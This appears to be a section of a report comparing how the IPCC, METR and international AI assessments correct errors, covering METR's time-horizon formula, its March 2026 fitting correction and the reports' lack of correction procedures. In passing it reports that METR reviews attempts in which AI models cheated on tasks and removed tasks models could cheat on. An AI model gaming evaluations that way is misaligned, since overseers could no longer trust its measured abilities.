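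A larger test is planned. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* is a preregistration, a public plan filed before data collection, for comparing 20 short texts on one large American sample. The plan is to test them all in one study because existing results come from very different designs. Communicating uncertainty, for example, raises trust on average but lowers it in some studies.

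### Trust among governments

Polls usually survey the public rather than officials, so the evidence on governments' trust in the IPCC comes mostly from what they did. In December 2010, eleven months after the IPCC admitted the glacier error, countries in the UN climate talks reached an agreement at Cancún, Mexico. It justified deep cuts in emissions "as documented in the Fourth Assessment Report", the report that contained the false date. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, which it delivered in 2018. Governments also continued to approve the IPCC's summaries line by line in two further assessments.

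The Dutch Parliament had asked for an audit and the UN for a review of procedures, which implies that both meant to keep using the assessments. The reviews may also have made that easier, since a minister questioned about the glacier error could point to PBL's finding that the main conclusions stood. This may be the clearest benefit of outside scrutiny here, although it is inferred from the order of events.

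There were exceptions. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted, mostly along party lines, to end American funding for the IPCC, but the Senate did not pass the bill. At the 2018 climate talks in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming. Three of the four were among the world's largest oil producers, and the dispute was not about a mistake in the text.

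Continued use of the IPCC's assessments is only limited evidence of continued trust. Governments helped to write the summaries, and no rival body offered a comparable assessment, so an official who trusted the IPCC less would still have had to cite it. An adviser who doubts a panel can also keep citing it in public but ask national scientists to check its findings first, without anyone outside the ministry knowing.

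## How AI evaluation bodies correct their measurements

An IPCC erratum can pass through several groups of officials before it is posted, but an evaluation body publishes its measurements on its own website and can replace a wrong number as soon as its staff find the error. METR did this on 3 March 2026, when it corrected the calculation behind its time horizons, which international AI reports also use. It later published the equations, so outsiders can trace the error from the formula to the headline figure.

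### What a time horizon is

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. An AI model's time horizon is the task length at which METR's curve predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon does not show how long the model works.

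METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version it adopted in January 2026 uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to find which of several files contains a login key, which takes a person a second or two. One of the longest is to train a language model without using division or exponentiation. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no such times for a task, a researcher estimates how long the task would take a person. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

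The curve that METR fits to these results has a simple form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.8, the 80% horizon is about 1.8 hours. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR about the measure's limits, warned that the two horizons are not fully independent because a curve with only two parameters has to fit all the data.

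### How the penalty distorted the curve

METR's software fits the curve by finding the values of h and β that make a model's actual passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026 it also subtracted β² from the score it maximised. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation, and they often use it to keep a curve from fitting noise. Here it favoured flat curves, and METR's staff later saw no good reason to pull the slope towards zero.

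A curve that is too flat lowers the 80% horizon, as the example with 10 hours shows. It can also raise the 50% horizon of a strong model and lower that of a weak one, because the results constrain the curve only at lengths where there are tasks. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its results fix the upper part of the curve. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. With a slope of 0.8, it reaches 50% at about 11.3 hours, and few tasks that long exist to check this estimate. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its results fix the lower part. If it succeeds on 20% of ten-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is 2.5 minutes with a slope of 1 and about 1.8 minutes with a slope of 0.8.

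The real effect was smaller, according to METR. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. Earlier models changed less at 50%, though some changed more at 80%. Because the penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, it also made progress look slightly faster than it was. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

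METR left the penalty in its code but multiplied the rest of the score by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

### Eleven days with the wrong number

METR seems to have found the mistake itself, according to a forum commenter, tdko, who wrote about the correction when it came out. The commenter added that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had dropped from 14.5 hours to 12. In its own explanation, METR does not name the person who noticed the mistake or give the date when the penalty entered the code. If the penalty was there from the first publication in March 2025, the mistake went uncorrected for almost a year.

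For most of that time the mistake did little harm. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said on a podcast that the penalty hardly mattered while METR had plenty of data, but flattened the curve too much once models could do nearly all the tasks (*The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, transcript edited by The Transcript Desk). The 14.5-hour figure was on the results page for only 11 days, from 20 February to 3 March, whereas the IPCC's glacier date stood for about 33 months.

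But those 11 days drew a lot of attention. Six days before the correction, Coast FM's news report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said METR's latest result had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked".

In the comments on a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, one reader had pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was almost exactly on the old trend line, while the excitement had been about its 50% horizon. Another had passed on a METR researcher's suspicion that noise had inflated the 50% horizons of several recent models. A curve that is too flat produces this pattern by making the 50% horizon too high and the 80% horizon too low, but the gap between the two can also widen when a model fails a few very easy tasks.

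METR's routine checks were not designed to catch a fault of this kind. Before publishing a result, its staff test the model on a small practice set, look for attempts in which the model cheated, and have several people review the suspicious ones, which usually takes at least one or two weeks. These checks cover the tasks and the attempts, but the penalty was applied afterwards, in the statistical analysis. Barnes concluded that people should always look at their data on a graph.

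### What METR told its readers

The results page has a dated list of updates that serves as a correction log, although most entries record newly tested models. The entry for 3 March reads: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It does not give the size or direction of the change, or the old figures. METR also appears to have announced the fix on X, since its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions "a modelling error correction" and seems to link to a post there.

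Alexander Barry's full explanation followed on 20 March, 17 days after the fix. It gave the formula with and without the penalty, described which models the penalty had affected and in which direction, and charted the old and new results for every model. The IPCC gives less detail for most of its errata, which seldom include a reason.

Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast AI progress in January and now works at METR, was using the new figure of 12 hours two days after the fix. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she did not take the 12 hours literally because the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

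Outside METR, the correction was reported backwards. A podcast host told Barnes that METR had found a possibly better method, in which all models share one slope, and that it would raise 50% horizons by about 35%. Barry had written the opposite: alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Barnes replied that the difference was small compared with the error bars, and neither she nor her colleague David Rein corrected the direction. *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, a post on the software company MindStudio's blog, then repeated the reversed claim in its title. It also said that the penalty had lowered the 50% horizon, when for recent models it had raised it. A line in the update list such as "recent 50% horizons fall by up to 20%" would have made it harder to get the direction wrong.

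### Larger doubts than the penalty

Barry thought one clear mistake would make people worry about others, so he tested other parts of the calculation. He concentrated on Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure. The figures below come from his analysis, except the first, which tdko reported, and the shared-slope figure, which follows from his published results.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
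|---|---|
| With the penalty | 14.5 hours |
| Without the penalty (the published figure) | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Using one slope for all models | about 8.3 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 5.3 hours |

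In the third row, a model that passed every easy task would have a shorter horizon than the real Opus 4.6, even though it would be the better model. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the whole fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Occasional failures on easy tasks therefore raise the headline number, as the penalty did.

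The public tasks matter because an AI company could train a model on them. They make up about 15% of the set, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. Leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of four machine learning research tasks. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded on these 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspected that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

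The task lengths are also rough. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because the data are noisy, the longest task lengths are likely to be too long, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. He thought correcting for this might lower recent 50% horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

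Nearly all the reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons. The lower estimates mostly stayed inside METR's published confidence interval, so Barry did not treat the differences as errors, and METR kept its method. That is consistent, since the penalty had no good justification and the other choices do. But the published figure for Opus 4.6 is close to the top of the range that defensible methods produce, and the chart does not show this.

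When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart on 8 May 2026, it warned more bluntly that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### The new tasks of January 2026

METR made a separate, larger change five weeks before the March correction. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how, on 29 January, METR revised its original set of 170 tasks by adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a widely used open-source system that the UK AI Security Institute developed. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human completion times for only five of these.

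The effect on individual models was often bigger than that of the penalty:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two task sets measure slightly different things. It published the old and new estimates side by side with their confidence intervals and kept the old series available on its results page.

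Most of this change was a revision, because METR had better and longer tasks than before, but part of it corrected avoidable errors. METR generally dropped or altered tasks because their descriptions were confusing, models could cheat on them, or their scoring contained errors. It dropped or altered 68 of the original 170 tasks, though some of those changes affected only the estimated human time. It did not list how many tasks had faulty scoring or calculate how much those faults had shifted the published horizons. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the 55% rise in GPT-5's horizon came from harder tasks and how much from repaired ones.

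METR printed every old and new figure for its January revision but did not separate out the errors. When it made the March correction, it named the error the same day but left out the figures. The January announcement still gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR calculated with the penalty, and does not mention the later correction.

### When the test itself is wrong

A faulty scoring rule is harder to find than a faulty formula because someone has to read what the models did. METR's staff hold regular sessions to read records of the models' attempts. Rein said they had often found failures that were not the model's fault, such as a task that needed internet access in an environment without it, and passes the model had not earned.

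Automatic tests can also pass work that a person would reject. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, runs automated tests on models' solutions to real problems from open-source software projects. In March 2026 METR reported that the projects would reject about half of the solutions that pass. A project may reject working code because it is badly organised, so this is not necessarily an error in the benchmark. But it is an error to read a score as the share of problems that a model can solve in practice, and changing the test code would not fix that. METR's own tasks have the same limitation, and its staff have found that AI systems do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

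In a randomised trial, METR found that AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. A follow-up suggested that newer tools speed developers up considerably, but METR warned in its progress report that the method no longer works well, because some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to make the work much faster and did not want to risk having to do it without AI.

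Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 2.5 hours in 10, or 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five faster jobs out of the study, the researchers measure a saving of one hour in seven, or 14%. It is also unclear how much of a developer's time each job took when the developer runs several AI agents at once.

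The finding about early 2025 is outdated because newer tools have replaced the ones it tested. The follow-up would have contained an avoidable error if METR had presented its raw result as the true speed-up. Instead, METR said the real gain was probably larger than the data suggested and began looking for other methods, such as analysing records of programmers' sessions with AI agents.

### Open data and no outside judge

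METR's greatest advantage over most assessment panels is that outsiders can redo its calculations from its published code and data, and several have done so.

Before the March fix, the forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A METR researcher replied in the comments that the fitted curve already reflects much of that variation, and the critic withdrew part of the post's description of METR's method. A statistician who works with METR reported that his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as the published ones. He had first written that they were shorter, but corrected this after another reader pointed out the mistake. The exchange did not settle which value was right, but everyone could see the arguments, whereas Nic Lewis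 could not when he complained to the IPCC about climate sensitivity.

Later checks were more systematic. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. His curves also predicted results better than METR's method did, and he recommended publishing diagnostic plots beside the horizons. Six weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's successor to the January estimates, included a section of robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics.

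An outside check on 29 November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined METR's data on how long tasks take people. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%, a larger change than the March correction and in the opposite direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The published data do not show whether METR did this, and ErnestScribbler asked it for the missing information. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* had already criticised METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers, and for not being open enough about it.

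Anyone can therefore challenge METR's calculations, but no outside body is required to rule on the challenge. METR's staff decide what counts as a mistake, as they did with the penalty, and the results page describes no procedure for reporting one. If an outsider publishes a better method, METR can adopt it, answer it or ignore it. So far its staff have engaged with critics, often in public and within days, but that depends on who works there and how busy they are.

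Outside checks will become harder as the tests change. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Outsiders can rerun a curve fit from published data, but to check those scores they would need the designs and experts willing to judge them again.

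METR also cannot reach everyone who has used an old figure. Epoch AI, a research group, takes the horizons in its *METR Time Horizons* directly from METR's analysis, so it has to watch for changes. A report that quoted 14.5 hours in February has no such link. Its readers who checked METR's results page would find a figure of about 12 hours and a line about a mistake, but no mention that the figure had ever been 14.5.

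## How international AI assessments handle errors now

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, both written for governments, use figures from METR. If METR later replaces a figure, the old one stays in the published report. Their founding documents explain how experts write the reports, but not what happens when somebody finds a mistake after publication.

### Who has the last word on the International AI Safety Report

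The rules for the first report date from February 2024. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave Yoshua Bengio, as Chair, the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. The Expert Advisory Panel had to meet at least twice during each report and comment on drafts. A Secretariat collected the comments and coordinated the edits. If panel members disagreed, Bengio and the Secretariat looked for consensus, and Bengio decided if they couldn't reach it. Members who still objected to the near-final text could add their view in a footnote or an appendix.

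The British government's press release described these rules as inspired by best practice in bodies such as the IPCC. As at the IPCC, governments nominate experts, the text must stay neutral on policy, and writers may cite high-quality work that no journal has peer-reviewed. But the rules contain nothing about errors found after publication, even though the IPCC's error protocol was by then more than twelve years old. They also do not require the Secretariat to publish reviewers' comments, although the IPCC publishes its own.

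The omission made some sense in 2024. The government planned two versions of a single report about six months apart, so the second version could correct errors in the first. It also wanted the rules reviewed before any further report. The rules are on a UK government web page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). By October 2025, four months before the second edition, the page had recorded only one change since it first appeared, a new list of panel members, so it is unclear whether the second edition had rules of its own.

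Outside specialists read early drafts of that edition, and a combined draft then went to the advisory panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Five of those organisations, including the Alan Turing Institute and SaferAI, are also listed as affiliations of some of the report's writers. IPCC officials have complained about a similar overlap between Review Editors and the authors they check.

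The edition is inconsistent about who its authors are. One page describes a writing team of more than 30, guided by over 100 experts, while the introduction counts the 100 experts as part of the writing team. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual in the writing and advisory groups. The edition does give Bengio ultimate responsibility, so someone with a complaint knows who can act on it. He could approve a correction in an afternoon, without the consultations that the IPCC needs. But under the 2024 rules, nobody outside the project can make him do so or hear an appeal if he refuses.

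### What a reader can find after publication

The 2026 edition gives an e-mail address at a British government department for "any enquiries", but does not mention errors or promise a reply. The title page is dated "February 2026", and the front pages carry no version number or list of changes. Anyone who downloaded the PDF in February and again in April would have to compare the two files to see whether the text had changed.

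The first full edition had something closer to a correction log, because British government web pages include a list of updates. The page for that edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), has two entries. The government published the report on 29 January 2025 and added translations of the executive summary on 18 February. It later withdrew the page, with a notice that directs readers to the report's own website for "updates and future reports" but does not mention corrections.

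The log therefore contains no corrections to a long report on a fast-moving subject. It seems likely that the report had errors worth correcting, since the IPCC found about 180 things to fix in its physical science volume. Probably nobody reported them while the page was live, or nobody thought the log was the place to record them.

The project's publicists recorded their changes more clearly. The International AI Safety Report (2026) issued a press release on 3 February, then reissued it with an opening notice that it had been changed. A note at the end lists an added link in the first paragraph and one more quotation. The changes were trivial, and the notice follows the news agency's standard form, but readers could see at once what was new. Neither the rules nor the edition's account of how it was produced provides for such a note on the report itself.

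### Key Updates as a remedy for ageing

The project deals with outdated statements mainly through short reports called Key Updates. It released the first, which covered capabilities and risks, on 15 October 2025, explaining that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The second, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The second full edition appeared ten weeks later.

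Eight and a half months passed between the first full edition and the first Key Update. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, an estimate of that length that was correct in January 2025 would have been less than half the actual length by October.

Key Updates also serve a different purpose from errata. Their writers choose subjects based on what has changed in the world, so a misread source would not qualify. A reader who found an avoidable error in the January text on a subject that neither update covered would have had to wait until the next edition for a correction, and might not have found the error acknowledged there either.

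The 2026 edition does tell readers about changes. It opens with a page of developments since the previous report, and each section has a part headed "Updates". The treatment varies by subject:

| Subject | Around early 2025 | February 2026 | What the 2026 edition tells readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that agents can reliably finish | Under 10 minutes | About half an hour | Gives both figures |
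| Main source of better performance | Larger models, with more data and computing power in initial training | Increasingly, refinement after initial training and extra computing power during use | Describes the shift |
| Expected pace of progress | Rapid | Rapid, with outcomes from stagnation to acceleration all plausible by 2030 | Finds developments largely consistent with the previous report |
| Bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright | Covered | Outside the scope | Explains the narrower focus in a footnote |

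These practices handle outdated statements well, and better than the American dietary guidelines did when they dropped the limit on cholesterol. But the updates in the two sections on capabilities describe only new systems, new investment and new uses, and none withdraws a sentence from the 2025 edition. Readers learn what has changed since then, but not whether any of the earlier text was wrong when the writers finished it.

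The ten-minute figure is apparently a later measurement of the systems that existed when the first full edition was published, because METR introduced its measure two months afterward, in March 2025. The figure shows how far the systems have advanced, but not how well the first edition judged them.

The fourth row raises a different problem. The 2026 edition dropped four subjects, so the 2025 text remains this project's most recent full account of them, but it is unclear from the footnote whether the writers still stand by that text. They point readers to other assessments of these broader issues, including the UN panel's.

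Bengio and colleagues describe existing reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". They note that nobody maintains a single, comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis.

### Where the half hour comes from

The 2026 edition says on its opening page that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" in coding that take a person about half an hour, but it gives no success rate there. Two later sections show that the claim is based on METR's 80% time horizon.

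The section on current capabilities says that the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on 25-minute tasks. The section on future capabilities gives the 80% figure as 30 minutes. The two sections seem to describe different models. METR estimated that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, succeeds half the time on tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the 25 minutes is presumably its 80% figure. In November METR added a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 80% figure was 32 minutes according to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The 30 minutes is probably that figure rounded. Both figures are about half an hour, but nobody reconciled the two sections.

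The citation is also slightly off. A chart of 80% horizons cites the 2025 paper in which METR introduced the measure, but that paper analysed models released only up to March 2025. The figures for later models must have come from elsewhere, most likely METR's results page. METR changes that page every few weeks or months, so a reader checking the half-hour figure would find the current number and not know which version the writers had used.

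"Reliably" overstates the performance of a system that fails one time in five. More than 20 pages after the claim, Bengio and colleagues write that an 80% success rate probably falls below the standard that many professional settings would require before letting a system work alone. When PBL's analysts audited the IPCC, they looked for statements that lost their qualifications in this way between the chapter and the summary. The word "some" keeps the claim from being false, much as "up to" did for the IPCC's warning about African harvests.

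An agent with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes can have a much higher or lower chance than 80% on a particular half-hour task. METR gives an example for GPT-5 near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An official deciding whether to hand over a particular job to an agent would need to know which group the job belonged to.

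### What METR's correction did to it

METR corrected its calculation on 3 March 2026, a month after the report came out. METR explained that the faulty penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons, so the report's figure of half an hour was probably a little too short. METR's written explanation gives no corrected 80% figures for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its formula can be used to estimate how much they might change. A 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes imply a slope of about 0.81. If the corrected slope were 0.9 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would rise to about 29 minutes. That would still round to half an hour, a figure rough enough that a small correction is unlikely to overturn it.

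Other choices in METR's method matter more. Using other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, and allowing for errors in the task lengths might add about 20%. Excluding public tasks lowers the horizons of most recent models. The two sentences on half-hour and two-hour tasks omit this uncertainty. In METR's January figures, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks and 2.3 times the estimate on the new ones.

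New models changed the picture far more than the correction did:

- The report's writers used evidence published before December 2025. On 19 December METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The printed figure of "just over two hours" was therefore less than half of METR's highest by the time the report appeared.
- On 29 January, five days before publication, METR's new task set raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by more than half.
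- On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its corrected 80% horizon seems to be slightly over an hour, since METR writes that a change to the data on easy tasks would almost double it to more than two.

The half-hour estimate for the 80% horizon initially held up better than the two-hour estimate for the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than earlier models, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so a reader who relied on the 80% figure in early February was still roughly up to date. By seventeen days after publication, Opus 4.6 had made that figure outdated.

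All three changes came after the cut-off date, so they made statements outdated but were not errors the report's writers could have avoided. The penalty is harder to classify. METR could have avoided it, but the report's writers could hardly have known about a flaw in a published measurement that METR had not yet found. The IPCC faced a similar case when a paper it had cited gave the wrong sensitivity for a climate model, and it issued a correction although its own rule arguably did not require one. The AI report's 2024 rules give no guidance on whether to correct such errors.

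It is unclear whether the half-hour figure has been amended since March. An amendment would change the figure little, but the projections built on it are more fragile. Bengio and colleagues used the seven-month doubling time to project that AI systems could complete software projects lasting several days by the end of the decade. Growth from 30 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes a little over six doublings. At seven months each, starting from late 2025, agents would reach 40 hours in the summer of 2029. If 80% horizons instead kept doubling every 131 days, METR's January estimate for 50% horizons since 2023, agents would reach 40 hours in early 2028. That difference would matter to a government planning for 2029, so a note on the projection would be more useful than one on the half-hour figure.

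The press release said AI systems had completed some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", again without giving a success rate. That is consistent with the 50% horizon, as the half hour is with the 80% horizon. But a journalist who read the press release and an official who read the report's opening page could have come away with estimates several times apart, even though both were correct and came from the same project on the same day.

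### The UN panel's commitment to revision

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 applicants recommended by the Secretary-General. No more than two members may share a nationality. They first met on 3 March and had to present their work to governments in Geneva only four months later, on 6 and 7 July. The UN had described this work as the panel's first annual report, but the published document is called preliminary.

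The preliminary report is more explicit about becoming outdated than the International AI Safety Report is. The preliminary report's introduction says AI is moving so fast that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision" (United Nations). The panel promises to update the report progressively during the year and issue thematic briefs as developments arise. Its mandate also allows it to brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

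The panel justifies this commitment by the speed of the field, not by the possibility that its members misread something. It does not explain in the introduction whether it will edit the July text or publish new documents beside it. If it edited the text, readers would need a correction log to see what had changed. If it published new documents, they would need a notice on the old text pointing to the new one.

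In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" should be "unanimous". The error is inconsequential, and a one-line erratum would correct it. But a reader who noticed it would find only one contact address in the opening pages, and that address is for questions about copyright and permissions.

### Working methods and independence

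The UN's public description of the panel covers how members are chosen, what they must produce and who supports them, but it includes much less about how they work. The panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The description includes nothing about outside review of drafts, published comments, rules of procedure or how to report an error. The founding arrangements evidently left the panel to work out its own methods, and it may have adopted some since March.

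There are fair reasons for this. If governments had written detailed procedures, they could have used them to control the findings, as some try to do at the IPCC. It is also early, and the IPCC took more than two decades to adopt an error procedure. But the preliminary report is already circulating, and governments received it at a meeting meant to inform their AI policy discussions.

The UN panel may also find it hard to decide who can admit a mistake. Bengio has the final word on the International AI Safety Report, but the UN panel has two co-chairs and 40 members, none of whom has to endorse all of its text, which represents "a broad consensus". If someone challenged a sentence, the co-chairs might need to find out whether the consensus had ever included it. The UN could not settle the matter, because the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That protects the scientists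 from political pressure, but it also means no outside body can require a correction.

Independence is the other weak point. The UN says the panel will safeguard its integrity by having members serve in a personal capacity and requiring them to disclose financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. This is a sensible start, but it does not yet demonstrate independence. The UN's explanation does not cover whether the public can see the disclosures, who assesses them or what happens when a member has a conflict, which matters in practice because some members come from the private sector. In 2026, fifteen years after the IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy, its officials were still complaining that people did not know what happened after they declared an interest.

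The panel is also not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Both reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma" to describe the difficulty policymakers face. Shared members could help a correction in one report reach the other quickly, but they also make it more likely that both reports will overlook the same problems, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

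The February and July reports give different figures for the growth of software task lengths, without explanation. The February report gives a doubling time of about seven months. The July report gives "four to seven months", citing one study that is evidently METR's. The range probably combines two periods, since METR measured about seven months from 2019 and about four from 2023, but a reader could easily mistake it for uncertainty about a single rate. The UN panel's executive summary doesn't give a success rate, date the two ends of the range or mention the February figure. An official who had read both reports would have to go back to METR to find out whether the evidence had changed or one of the panels had misread it.

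## Which correction practices would work for AI assessments

Neither of the two international AI assessments appears to have a procedure for correcting its reports, but the UN panel could adopt one quickly. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules and passed a vague resolution instead. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules, whereas at the IPCC all the member governments decide them together. At most five people would therefore need to agree on an error procedure before the first full report in 2027.

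### How far to copy the IPCC

Researchers disagree about how good a model the IPCC is. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, run pilot projects based on the IPCC's process, and praises the IPCC's summaries for presenting the consensus in a form that policymakers can use. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommended in 2024 that an AI panel involve policymakers as the IPCC does. But this involvement makes the summaries the slowest part of an IPCC report to correct, because governments have a say in each erratum.

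*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, is more critical. Participants liked that the IPCC draws on many independent models and has one body combine the results. But they thought that working by consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. That is a harsh test, since a forecast can be below the upper range and still be accurate. The worry about pressure still applies to AI, because developers have commercial reasons to want low estimates.

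A company has the staff and the motive to report every sentence that exaggerates the dangers of its product. Campaigners will report some sentences that understate them, but they seldom have the company's data. A panel that only responded to reported errors could therefore come to understate the dangers, even if each correction it made was right. To offset this, it would have to look for errors itself, for instance by repeating PBL's audit on a sample of passages every year. Nobody appears to have tried this on an AI assessment.

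### Where claims go and which ones count

Setting up a public address for reports of errors takes little effort, and the glacier case supports having one. Under the protocol that the IPCC adopted in 2011, anyone else in the organisation who receives such a report forwards it to the Secretariat, which records it. If that rule had existed in 2006, there would have been a record of Georg Kaser's warning about the 2035 date. The IPCC keeps its record internal, but an AI panel could publish each entry when the case closes, with a sentence or two explaining the decision.

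AI panels would also need to forward reports of errors to the organizations that produced the figures. The panels take many of their figures from a few evaluation bodies, so a complaint about a time horizon is usually about METR's calculation. The panel's staff could send it to METR the same day and record that METR is checking it.

The IPCC limits claims of error to factual mistakes that the authors could have avoided. This limit is worth keeping because it excludes differences of opinion, but an AI panel's rule should also cover figures that the writers copied correctly and the source later withdrew. The IPCC has corrected such inherited errors at its own discretion. An AI panel should be required to correct them because it often relies on measurements that are only weeks old.

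An IPCC-style rule would not treat the use of a defensible method as an error of fact just because a better one exists. In his analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry compared methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. Giving all models the same slope predicted best, yet METR kept a separate slope for each model. If someone claimed that the published horizons were therefore wrong, the rule would rightly reject the claim.

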